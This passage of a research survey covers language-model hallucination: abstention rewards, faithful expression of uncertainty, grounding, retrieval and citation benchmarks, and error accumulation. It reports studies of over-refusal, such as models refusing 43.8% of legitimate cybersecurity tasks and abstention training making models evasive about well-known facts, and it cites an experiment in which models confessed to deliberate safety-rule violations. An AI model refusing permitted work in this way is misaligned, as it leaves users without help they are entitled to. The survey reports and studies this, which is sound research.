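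| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it again reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, but their main score also counts an abstention as 0, so it favors the model trained with that reward. If the score gave half a point for an abstention, the model trained with the highest abstention reward would come out ahead, 51.6 to 49.2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the abstention reward as a direct control over this trade-off, and finds that moderate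 values work well, particularly in larger models.

### Over-refusal and collapse

Several methods from 2026 try to make abstention training discard fewer good answers. *KARL* (2026) observes that earlier methods with an explicit abstention option still refuse too much and lose accuracy. It ties training to what the model knows. *TIAR* (2026) adapts to the difficulty of each question, so the developer doesn't have to choose a penalty by hand.

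*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information and sets a different abstention reward for each question. It estimates the model's chance of success, p, and gives a reward of 1 − p for abstaining. At p = 0.2, the reward for abstaining is 0.8, while trying to answer yields 0.2 on average. At p = 0.7, those figures are 0.3 and 0.7. The two choices still break even at 50%, but the gap between them widens quickly on either side. The method also lowers the reward for abstaining whenever the model starts to refuse too often.

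Training that allows abstention needs a safeguard because a model can get stuck abstaining. If it abstains in all ten attempts at a question, for example, every attempt earns the same reward, so subtracting the average reward leaves zero for each. The algorithm has nothing to reinforce, and the model may never try to answer the question again, even if it could have learned the answer. According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), abstention can also disable the penalty that normally keeps a model close to its original version.

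A model that had collapsed in this way would get a perfect score on a test that counted only wrong answers. *AgentAbstain* (2026) therefore measures both excessive and insufficient abstention. It also cites a finding that models refused 43.8% of legitimate cybersecurity tasks. Those refusals come mostly from safety training rather than a lack of knowledge, so the methods above wouldn't fix them. Yona and colleagues warn that training a model to decline obscure questions often makes it evasive about well-known facts, or less helpful with reasoning, programming and creative writing, and they recommend testing for these side effects.

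### How current models came to hallucinate less

The results above for fine-tuning and TruthRL come from open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The largest recent change in a leading company's models came from Google. Figures from late 2025 in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* imply that Gemini 3 Pro answered about 40% of the AA-Omniscience questions wrongly. Those wrong answers made up more than 80% of the questions it didn't get right, which is the test's hallucination rate. Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% on a harder version of the test.

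Google does not appear to have published how it achieved this. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concentrates on misuse and loss of control. When Google announced the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon in October, it released no technical report and didn't disclose the model's size, according to Franzen (2026) in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*. Werth had already criticized Google for withholding an earlier model's hallucination rates while Anthropic and OpenAI published safety metrics for their models, in *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns*.

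Readers depend on outside tests to compare the companies. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each at maximum effort. A gap as large as the one between these models and Argon could come from rewards like TruthRL's, a stricter rule for when to answer, or a separate model that checks answers before users see them. The published scores don't show which of these Google used, if any.

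### The case that abstention must cost useful answers

Yona and colleagues argue that methods like these face a limit that better rewards won't remove. They think models have become more factual mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at identifying which facts they lack. They conjecture that models may never be able to perfectly separate their true answers from their false ones.

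Yona and colleagues base this partly on published AUROC values, which measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On realistic factual questions, most methods score between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of questions wrong. To reduce its errors to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to discard about 28%, and this share fell below 5% only at 0.95 or above.

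Yona and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to confess to misbehavior. The models learned to admit deliberate violations of safety rules, but not hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally. The confession training may instead have been unsuited to factual questions, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the AUROC values.

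The strongest objection is that models may contain better information about truth than researchers can currently extract. Yona and colleagues agree that this information is worth looking for, but doubt that the search will succeed for all rare facts, since probes trained to detect truth often fail on new kinds of statements.

### What Argon and Carbon suggest

Google's two models allow a rough test of the conjecture. Argon gets 48% of questions right and about 2% wrong, and declines nearly all the rest. To know how many good answers this caution costs, one would have to make Argon guess, and no such result seems to be public. But it is possible to work out what different outcomes would imply. If we treat answering as high confidence and declining as low confidence, then

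AUROC = ½ × (1 + share of potential right answers given − share of potential wrong answers given).

| Declined questions Argon could have guessed right | Right answers lost | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.93 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.89 |
| 30% | 24% | 0.85 |
| 40% | 29% | 0.82 |

The first rows are probably the most accurate. When Kalai and colleagues made GPT-5-mini guess on a different set of questions, only about 9% of its additional answers were right. Unless Argon would have guessed right more than three times as often, it separates its right answers from its wrong ones better than the range Yona and colleagues reported. By the same formula, the simple consistency check that Kalai and colleagues ran on Gemini 3 Pro scored about 0.77.

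This counts against the pessimistic numbers more than against the conjecture. Argon still makes some errors and presumably withholds some right answers, so it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The test may also make this easier than everyday use does, because a model could avoid many errors by declining whole topics it knows little about, without judging each answer. Still, Google reduced the share of wrong answers from about 40% to 2% while accuracy stayed near 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models become more factual mainly by learning more facts.

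Carbon is more accurate than Argon but has a higher hallucination rate, 11% at high reasoning effort. This may not support the conjecture, because Carbon doesn't look much worse than Argon at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If both models could have guessed 20% of their declined questions right, Carbon's AUROC would be 0.88 and Argon's 0.89. Carbon answers about 12.5 percentage points more of the questions than Argon does, which adds ten points of right answers and 2.5 points of wrong ones. It has more knowledge, and its higher hallucination rate probably also reflects a lower confidence threshold for answering.

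Reasoning effort seems to affect how much risk Carbon takes, since Artificial Analysis measured a rate of only 4% at medium effort. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning increased hallucination or made models abstain less, and they suggest that training rewards models for completing a line of reasoning over giving up. Carbon's extra answers include four right ones for each wrong one, which is useful to someone who can check them but not where an error does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

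### Faithful uncertainty as a third course

Yona and colleagues propose that a model unsure of an answer give it with the right amount of doubt, instead of withholding it or stating it as fact. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If it abstains, users lose 60 right answers. If it states all 100 as facts, users get 40 hallucinations. If it introduces each with "I think, but I'm not sure", users get the 60 right answers, and the 40 wrong ones come with a warning. Carbon could likewise give its extra answers and mark the doubtful ones.

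Faithful uncertainty means that the doubt in a model's wording matches its underlying uncertainty, which researchers usually estimate by asking the same question repeatedly. "I'm confident" should mean that the model would give the same answer again, and "I'm not sure" should mean that it might well give a conflicting one. Researchers can check this using only the model, and the standard applies to each answer separately, unlike calibration.

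A faithful model can still mislead, because if it gives the same wrong answer every time, it will state that answer with full confidence. Yona and colleagues call these cases honest mistakes, and expect that only giving the model more knowledge will fix them. Tan and colleagues' study of self-consistent errors suggests that larger models may not make fewer of them.

### Training a model to word its doubt

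Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained small open models to give a confidence score with every sentence they wrote. The main reward was for scores that matched how consistently the model said the same thing across samples. Smaller rewards kept the model from neglecting accuracy, calibration and format.

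The new element is that the model must also predict how well it has done. If F is the share of its sentences whose scores are close enough to its actual consistency, and P is its prediction of that share, the method computes

Z = 1 − (P − F)².

For attempts with above-average faithfulness, it multiplies the faithfulness part of the training signal by 1 + Z. If three of four scores are close enough, F is 0.75. A model that predicted 0.75 then gets a multiplier of 2, and one that predicted 0.25 gets 1.75. This modestly favors attempts in which the model judged itself accurately.

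After training on 2,000 factual questions, a second model rewrites the first model's output, replacing the confidence scores with matching phrases such as "probably". Developers can change this step to suit different readers without retraining the first model.

The researchers measured faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged it over ten sets of questions. Lower Brier scores mean the model's underlying confidence is a better guide to whether it is right.

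| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no further training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with self-prediction | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, with self-prediction | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
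| GPT-5, with special prompting | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with special prompting | 0.70 | 78% | 0.15 |

After training, both small models were more faithful than GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the leading models earlier in 2026. Almost all of the improvement remained when the second model turned the scores into words. The training also worked well on mathematics and other tasks unlike the training questions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made Qwen3-8B slightly less faithful on average.

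These results support the claim that faithful wording is achievable, at least in small models, and show that it can conflict with what readers want to know. Llama's wording was less faithful after ordinary reinforcement learning than after the new method, but its underlying confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were true, with a Brier score of 0.20 instead of 0.26. A reader deciding whether to trust an answer might prefer the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, provided its wording conveyed that confidence. Liu and colleagues regard some trade-off between faithful wording and accurate confidence as inherent and leave the choice to developers.

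Training could also teach a model to express doubt without tracking what it knows, for example by hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. Yona and colleagues regard this as a basic problem for such research. The model's self-predictions in this experiment became more accurate during training, which is some evidence against the problem but doesn't prove that the model uses its own uncertainty.

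### How readers respond to doubt

Wording that matches a model's confidence helps only if readers accept and use it. One objection is that people prefer decisive answers, which may be partly why training on human preferences produces confident models. Yona and colleagues reply that hedges needn't cover a whole answer. A model can flag one date or one line of code as uncertain and state the rest plainly.

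Human raters compared the hedges in the rewritten answers of Liu, Caciularu and colleagues with those from an earlier method that fine-tunes models on a few fixed phrases. They preferred the new wording 95–98% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context. Both sets of answers expressed doubt, so the ratings don't show whether people would prefer answers that express none.

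Some evidence suggests that readers benefit when models express how confident they are. In their survey of metacognition, Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which faithful expressions of confidence, and confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones, significantly improved people's perception of a model's accuracy. Expressing doubt matters more when it leads to action, as in their example of a clinical system that says "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts or a patient's records are incomplete, so that a doctor reviews the case.

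A model with access to a search engine can look something up when it is uncertain. Yona and colleagues argue that search makes it more important for a model to recognize its uncertainty, because the model has to decide when its memory is good enough and how far to trust a document that contradicts that memory. They cite evidence that current search agents often look up information they could have supplied from memory.

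## Missing links to sources and to the world

Grounding is the connection between a model's output and something outside the model, such as a document, a search result or perception. Some linguists and philosophers doubt that a system trained only on text can connect words with things at all. Developers have a separate, more practical problem. A model's memory is out of date and incomplete, and it has no record of where its information came from. A model that looks something up before it answers no longer depends on memory alone, but the documents it finds are only more text, so search does not resolve the philosophical doubt.

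### Can text alone connect words with things?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression, such as "Open the window!", and i is something a speaker can intend by it. Understanding means getting from e to i. Text contains only the expressions, so the system sees one half of every pair.

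Their best-known illustration involves two people, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

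Bender and Koller's argument is stronger in the version without the octopus. They imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, without showing it what any program does, and then asking it to run one. In a parallel case, the model gets English text and a large set of photos with nothing linking the two, and has to say how many dogs in a new picture are jumping. They admit that both tests are unfair, and intend them to be, because the training data lacks the information needed to pass. A bigger model or more text of the same kind would not help.

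They also allow an exception for Java files that include unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. A learner that could recognize these tests would have partial grounding. Ordinary prose contains similar pairings, for example when someone writes down instructions and then reports what happened. Training on real text is therefore less restrictive than the thought experiments suggest.

In 2019 Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's leading models give sensible advice on such questions. The argument covers only systems trained solely to predict text, so the success of current models, which also learn from images, human ratings and the results of running code, doesn't refute it.

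### Replies to the octopus

The main reply concerns reference, the link between a word and the thing it names. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano. The sentence wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, even though his one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would not be referring to anyone.

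On a view that goes back to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of Peano's name leads back to Peano. In the same way, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm". A model's training text also has this kind of history, so a model that repeats Luke's sentence may also refer to Peano, whether or not it has access to that history.

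Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved this. Their conclusion depends on whether a model counts as a member of the community, and their evidence is mainly that chatbots use language in ordinary ways. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) takes a similar view, that a linguistic community can supply the causal connection between thought and the world.

This reply is about what a system's words refer to, and the octopus argument is about what the system can learn, so both could be right. The octopus's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though the octopus could not pick one out on a beach. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), which rejects the octopus test, likewise grants that a text-only model could not recognize a real bear.

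Luke's case also shows that reference does little to ensure accuracy, since he refers to Peano successfully and is still wrong about him. Calling a model's output false assumes some kind of reference, because a statement can be false only if its words are about something.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that a history of use explains how a model's words connect with earlier human uses, but does not fully explain what reference is. It discusses a distinction between referential grounding and four other kinds: sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. Relational grounding comes from the links between words, and text contains many such links. A model could therefore have strong grounding of one kind and none of another.

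Another reply is that the structure of language itself may supply the missing link. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the numerical representations a language model builds from text line up closely with those a vision model builds from images, after a simple linear transformation. The word "coconut" would then have roughly the same neighbors among words as a picture of a coconut has among pictures. In the case of the unlabeled photos, the text and the photos would contain matching patterns even though nobody had linked them. This doesn't help the octopus, which has no pictures to compare with its words. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines whether such a match is enough to make a representation stand for something real.

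Part of the disagreement is about the word "meaning". *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that the octopus argument is convincing if meaning is a relation between language and something outside it, but that researchers also use other definitions. Under the first definition, a translation program that built a rich model of the world from text, and consulted it for every sentence, would still work without meaning. Because that conclusion doesn't depend on what the program can do, it can't predict which of the program's answers will be wrong.

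### What text leaves out

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* treats the role of grounding as an open and partly empirical question. If text-only and grounded systems did not differ measurably on a task, there would be little reason to think that grounding matters for it. *Language writ large* starts instead from the conviction that models such as ChatGPT completely lack the sensory and bodily grounding that connects people's words with things. It suggests that regularities in human language at a very large scale might explain some of the models' apparent depth.

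In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared language models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's. People had rated properties such as how exciting each word is and how much they experience it by smell or through movements of the torso. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini the same instructions. For each model and property, they tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

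The four models showed no sign of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on properties unrelated to the senses or movement, compared with only four of 24 for the senses and two of 20 for movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images, rated visual properties more like people did, but they differ from the other two models in other ways too. All four models are long out of date, and rating smells as people do is not the same as stating facts correctly. The pattern still suggests that text conveys some aspects of the world much better than others.

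### Models that see can still misread a picture

Leading models now accept images, which gives them a connection to the world that the octopus lacked, but this connection is not yet reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

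The 73% is a share of errors, not an error rate. The five best models answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, even though the researchers had chosen prompts that at least one model failed. Of the final prompts, 58% include an image, so prompts with images would have accounted for 58% of the errors if every prompt had produced equally many. The published figures imply that a prompt with an image produced at least 1.9 times as many wrong answers, on average, as one without. A language model sorted the errors by cause, but a second model got a similar result, attributing 72% to perception.

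Longer reasoning helps much less with vision than with mathematical and rule-following tasks. Kelly and colleagues grouped the prompts into sets of four close variants and estimated how often a model would get a whole set right on four tries at each variant. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, this figure fell by 42 percentage points for mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only three for vision.

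One possible reason is that a model usually converts a picture into a fixed series of tokens once, before it starts to reason, while a person keeps looking back at it. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 85 picture puzzles that no short description can capture, such as following a tangled rope and listing the labels along it. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Agents that wrote and ran their own image-processing code reached 24.7–50.6%, but often failed to notice when the code had gone wrong.

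Those results date from July 2026, and both companies have since released stronger models. On the easier pictures in *Humanity's First Exam*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 90% of the vision sets right on every try, compared with 98% for mathematical and rule-following tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses on its 2,876 short questions about pictures that people find easy.

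When a model counts five mugs in a picture of four, its answer is unfaithful to a source that the user supplied. Fixing this error requires better perception or a separate check of the answer against the picture, and teaching the model more facts would not help.

### A memory without dates or sources

A language model stores what it learns in its parameters, which stop changing when training ends. The parameters contain no record of later events and nothing that marks a fact as out of date. A model also loses some of what it was trained on, and it stores common facts much more reliably than rare ones.

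The third weakness is that a trained model has no record of what it learned from each document, because every training text slightly adjusts the same parameters. If a user asks for a reference, the model can still write one, but it produces the author, title and year as it does any other text, by choosing probable tokens.

### Looking something up, step by step

Developers try to repair all three weaknesses with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Suppose a user asks how many questions there are in AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis cut from 6,000 to 3,000 in October 2026. A model trained shortly before the change would probably remember the old number. With retrieval, it could answer correctly as follows:

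1. **Query.** The model turns the question into search terms, such as "AA-Omniscience number of questions".
2. **Search.** A search engine returns a list of pages. They include the 2025 paper that introduced the test and the company's current description of its methods.
3. **Selection.** The software keeps the few passages that seem most relevant, because the prompt has limited room.
4. **Reading.** The model processes these passages together with the question and finds the figure 3,000.
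5. **Writing.** It answers that the current version has 3,000 questions.
6. **Citing.** It attaches a link to the description of methods.

For searching and selecting passages, many systems use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the subject of a text. If q is the embedding of the question and d that of a passage, the software ranks passages by

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|),

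which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

Every step can go wrong. If the model shortens the test's name to "Omniscience" in its query, the search may find nothing useful, and the model should tell the user so. If it answers 6,000 from memory instead, the user may well assume the number came from the search.

The software can also select a bad source. The 2025 paper comes from the test's creators, matches the question closely and is accurate about the version it describes, but its number is now wrong. An embedding represents what a passage is about, so similarity alone can't show that the passage is out of date or false. The software would also need to compare the pages' dates.

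Even with the right page in the prompt, the model has to choose between the 3,000 on the page and the 6,000 in its memory. No fixed rule works for every case. Always preferring the page would give the right answer about AA-Omniscience, but it would also lead the model to repeat a travel leaflet's claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The choice should depend on how reliable the page is and how likely the fact is to have changed since training. Such a change is fairly likely for a test and very unlikely for a capital.

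A model can also misread a reliable page. For example, Artificial Analysis removed 600 questions it had published, and a model could mistake that number for the size of the whole test.

Finally, the model might give the right number but link it to the 2025 paper. A reader who follows the link will find 6,000 and conclude that the model was wrong. A false claim with a real source is more harmful. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly cited the paper introducing SimpleQA but claimed that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper requires answers that do not change over time.

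Small failure rates compound along the chain. If each of the six steps independently worked 95% of the time, the whole chain would work about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). A system can do better if it notices a failed search and tries again.

### Checking whether citations support their claims

Fan and colleagues built the HalluHard benchmark to find errors that, like the one in the SimpleQA example, only a reader of the source would notice. Published in February 2026, it has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The model under test is instructed to cite sources for its factual claims.

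An automatic judge then checks the citations:

1. It takes up to five claims from each answer, along with their references.
2. It searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds, and opens full pages and PDF files instead of relying on the short extracts that search engines show.
3. It keeps the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the reference is correct and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

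Programming answers rarely have citations, so the judge instead checks for software packages or functions that don't exist. If it finds one, it counts the whole answer as a hallucination.

To test the judge, two graduate students spent around ten hours checking more than 120 claims about research papers. The judge agreed with them on 97% of references and 88% of the content. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content, so even careful readers sometimes differ about whether a source supports a claim.

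| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate of Opus 4.5, from 60% to 30%. A true claim with the wrong reference also counts as a hallucination, so the 60% does not mean that most of the model's statements were false. Without search, a model has to recall exact sources, and its memory has no record of them. The rate was slightly higher with search for GPT-5.2 on law and for Opus 4.5 on programming, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

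For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference was wrong. Subtracting this from the total leaves the claims whose reference is correct but does not support them.

| Model, research questions | Missing or wrong reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
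| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models, but the share of GPT-5.2's claims that cited a correct reference but were not supported by it barely changed. One cause is that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found, so they could not check the details. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedias, which probably explains part of the difference between the two models.

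The remaining errors are harder for users to catch. Anyone can detect an invented paper by searching for its title, but checking whether a real paper supports a claim requires reading it. Developers could make checking easier by giving models tools that open PDF files and by having them quote the passage behind each claim.

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are now several releases old. Within the GPT and Claude families, newer or larger models generally had lower hallucination rates on HalluHard, so today's leading models would probably do better than these two.

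### Legal research tools

Law seems well suited to retrieval because publishers already have large, well-organized collections of court decisions. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters advertised that its method avoided hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) ran the first preregistered test of such claims, fixing their plan before collecting results. The two companies' tools each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, but far more than the advertising suggested.

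The tools in that study are now outdated, but HalluHard reuses many of its questions. With web search, Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 33% of its legal claims and GPT-5.2 in about 36%. These figures are not comparable with the older ones, because HalluHard counts individual claims and the models it tested searched the open web instead of a legal database.

HalluHard's legal figures count invented court decisions together with real ones that don't support what the model wrote. A lawyer can catch an invented decision by looking it up, and so could software that checked every citation against a database before showing the answer. A real decision that the model has misdescribed would pass that check.

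More reasoning helped GPT-5.2 more than search did on the legal questions. Without search, its rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% whatever the effort. Fan and colleagues note that models that reason longer also tend to write longer answers with more claims, which creates more chances for error.

### When the right document is already there

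Some tests skip the search and give the model a document, so any failure must come from reading or writing. Vectara, a company that develops retrieval software, has ranked models this way since 2023 and now uses a larger and harder set of documents. Its original ranking used a small detection model to find unsupported content. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a replacement, a language model that judges each answer using hallucinations that people have labeled.

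According to CodingFleet, a company that offers access to many models, the rates on Vectara's test in mid-2026 included 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. If the figures are right, a small model was more faithful than two larger ones, possibly because larger models more often add accurate background that the document lacks, as human writers do.

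A model should also detect when a document doesn't contain the answer. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asks models 204 questions about a figure that is absent from a long document. In results updated in August 2026, GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence 98.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its score is not directly comparable.

### When search helps and when it misleads

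Search works best when a question has a short answer that a web page states directly. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with the 49% that Kalai and colleagues measured for GPT-5 without search. That is close to the maximum, since about 3% of the test's answers are wrong. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools also help on a Google benchmark. It adds that Google's own model ranks first on it, so independent replication would be valuable.

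Search is also useful for obscure facts, because models tend to guess at them. In a separate set of short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models declined to answer more often when a painting or paper was made up than when it was real but little known. They suggest that a real item leaves some trace in the training text, enough to encourage a guess but not enough to make the guess correct. A model that searched only when a name was completely unfamiliar would therefore fail to search on many of the questions where it most needs help.

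Search is more likely to mislead when the answer depends on a detail deep inside a source, or when the model sees only a title or summary. A citation then makes an unchecked claim look checked. A developer could run a judge like HalluHard's on each claim before the user sees it, and remove any that the cited source does not support. At 88% agreement with human readers, the judge would make some mistakes. It would also compare each claim only with the cited page, so it would accept an answer that AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions if the answer linked to the 2025 paper.

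## Errors that accumulate in long answers, and checking them

A biography or report can contain dozens of claims, so a model that rarely gets a single question wrong may still make at least one mistake in most of its long answers. Suppose each claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that an answer with 50 claims contains no error is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with a chance s of making no error is

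H = ln s / ln p.

If each claim in an answer independently has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that the whole answer is correct falls to one half after about 34 claims. At 99%, that takes about 69 claims, so halving the error rate roughly doubles how long an answer can be with the same chance of having no errors.

Real errors are not independent, so the 36% estimate can be too high or too low. It is too high if the 98% describes only the start of an answer and later claims are less reliable. It is too low if the 98% is an average and errors cluster in answers about subjects the model handles poorly. For example, if half of all answers had no errors and each claim in the other half had a 96% chance of being correct, the average would still be 98%, but about 56% of answers would contain no errors.

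A model chooses each token based on everything it has already written, so an early error can become a premise for later claims. This can increase the number of errors that follow, but it doesn't change the chance of a flawless answer, because the first error has already ruled that out.

### How one error leads to others

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes/no questions about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. The researchers chose questions for which a wrong answer would need a specific false claim to support it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677. In fact, 9,677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685.

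ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before working through the question. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 17%. When each model was shown its own false supporting claims in a new session, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models therefore made many of these claims to support a wrong first word, not because they lacked the knowledge. The recognition rates may be somewhat inflated, because every claim was false and a general tendency to answer "no" would have raised them.

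Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced them to at most 10% on prime numbers and 30% on flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained false claims of the same kind, because a mistake in an early step could cause mistakes in later ones.

Current reasoning models work through the steps without being asked, and this seems to protect them from some of their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and had them keep a running total as the words came up. The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to make a chosen share of the totals wrong. Ordinary models were less accurate at turn 100 when more of the earlier totals were wrong, and larger models were no more resistant. Earlier mistakes didn't affect models that reasoned before each answer. The task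 was simple addition, so the result may not carry over to factual writing.

False statements that a model didn't write can also mislead it. *PHRBench* (2026) added either true or false background to 460 questions on science and programming. Across 18 models, accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average with the false background. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 44.7%, the largest drop among the proprietary models. Models rarely both corrected the false statement and answered the question correctly.

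### Why later claims are less reliable

In ordinary factual writing, longer answers seem to be less accurate more because the model runs out of well-known facts than because early errors cause later ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of different lengths and found that 94.5% of claims were correct at about 100 words and 90.5% at about 500 words.

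To test whether early errors caused the decline, the researchers made the first sentence of each biography false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had the model continue from it. Accuracy in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy over the whole continuation rose slightly. Putting more text before a passage of fixed length made almost no difference either. But when the model wrote 400 words on one part of a person's life instead of 200 words on each of two parts, accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 points lower. The model apparently began with the facts it could recall most reliably and then added more doubtful ones.

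These results are compatible with the snowballing experiment, because few facts about an actor's career depend on their date of birth, while an explanation of why a number is not prime depends entirely on that conclusion.

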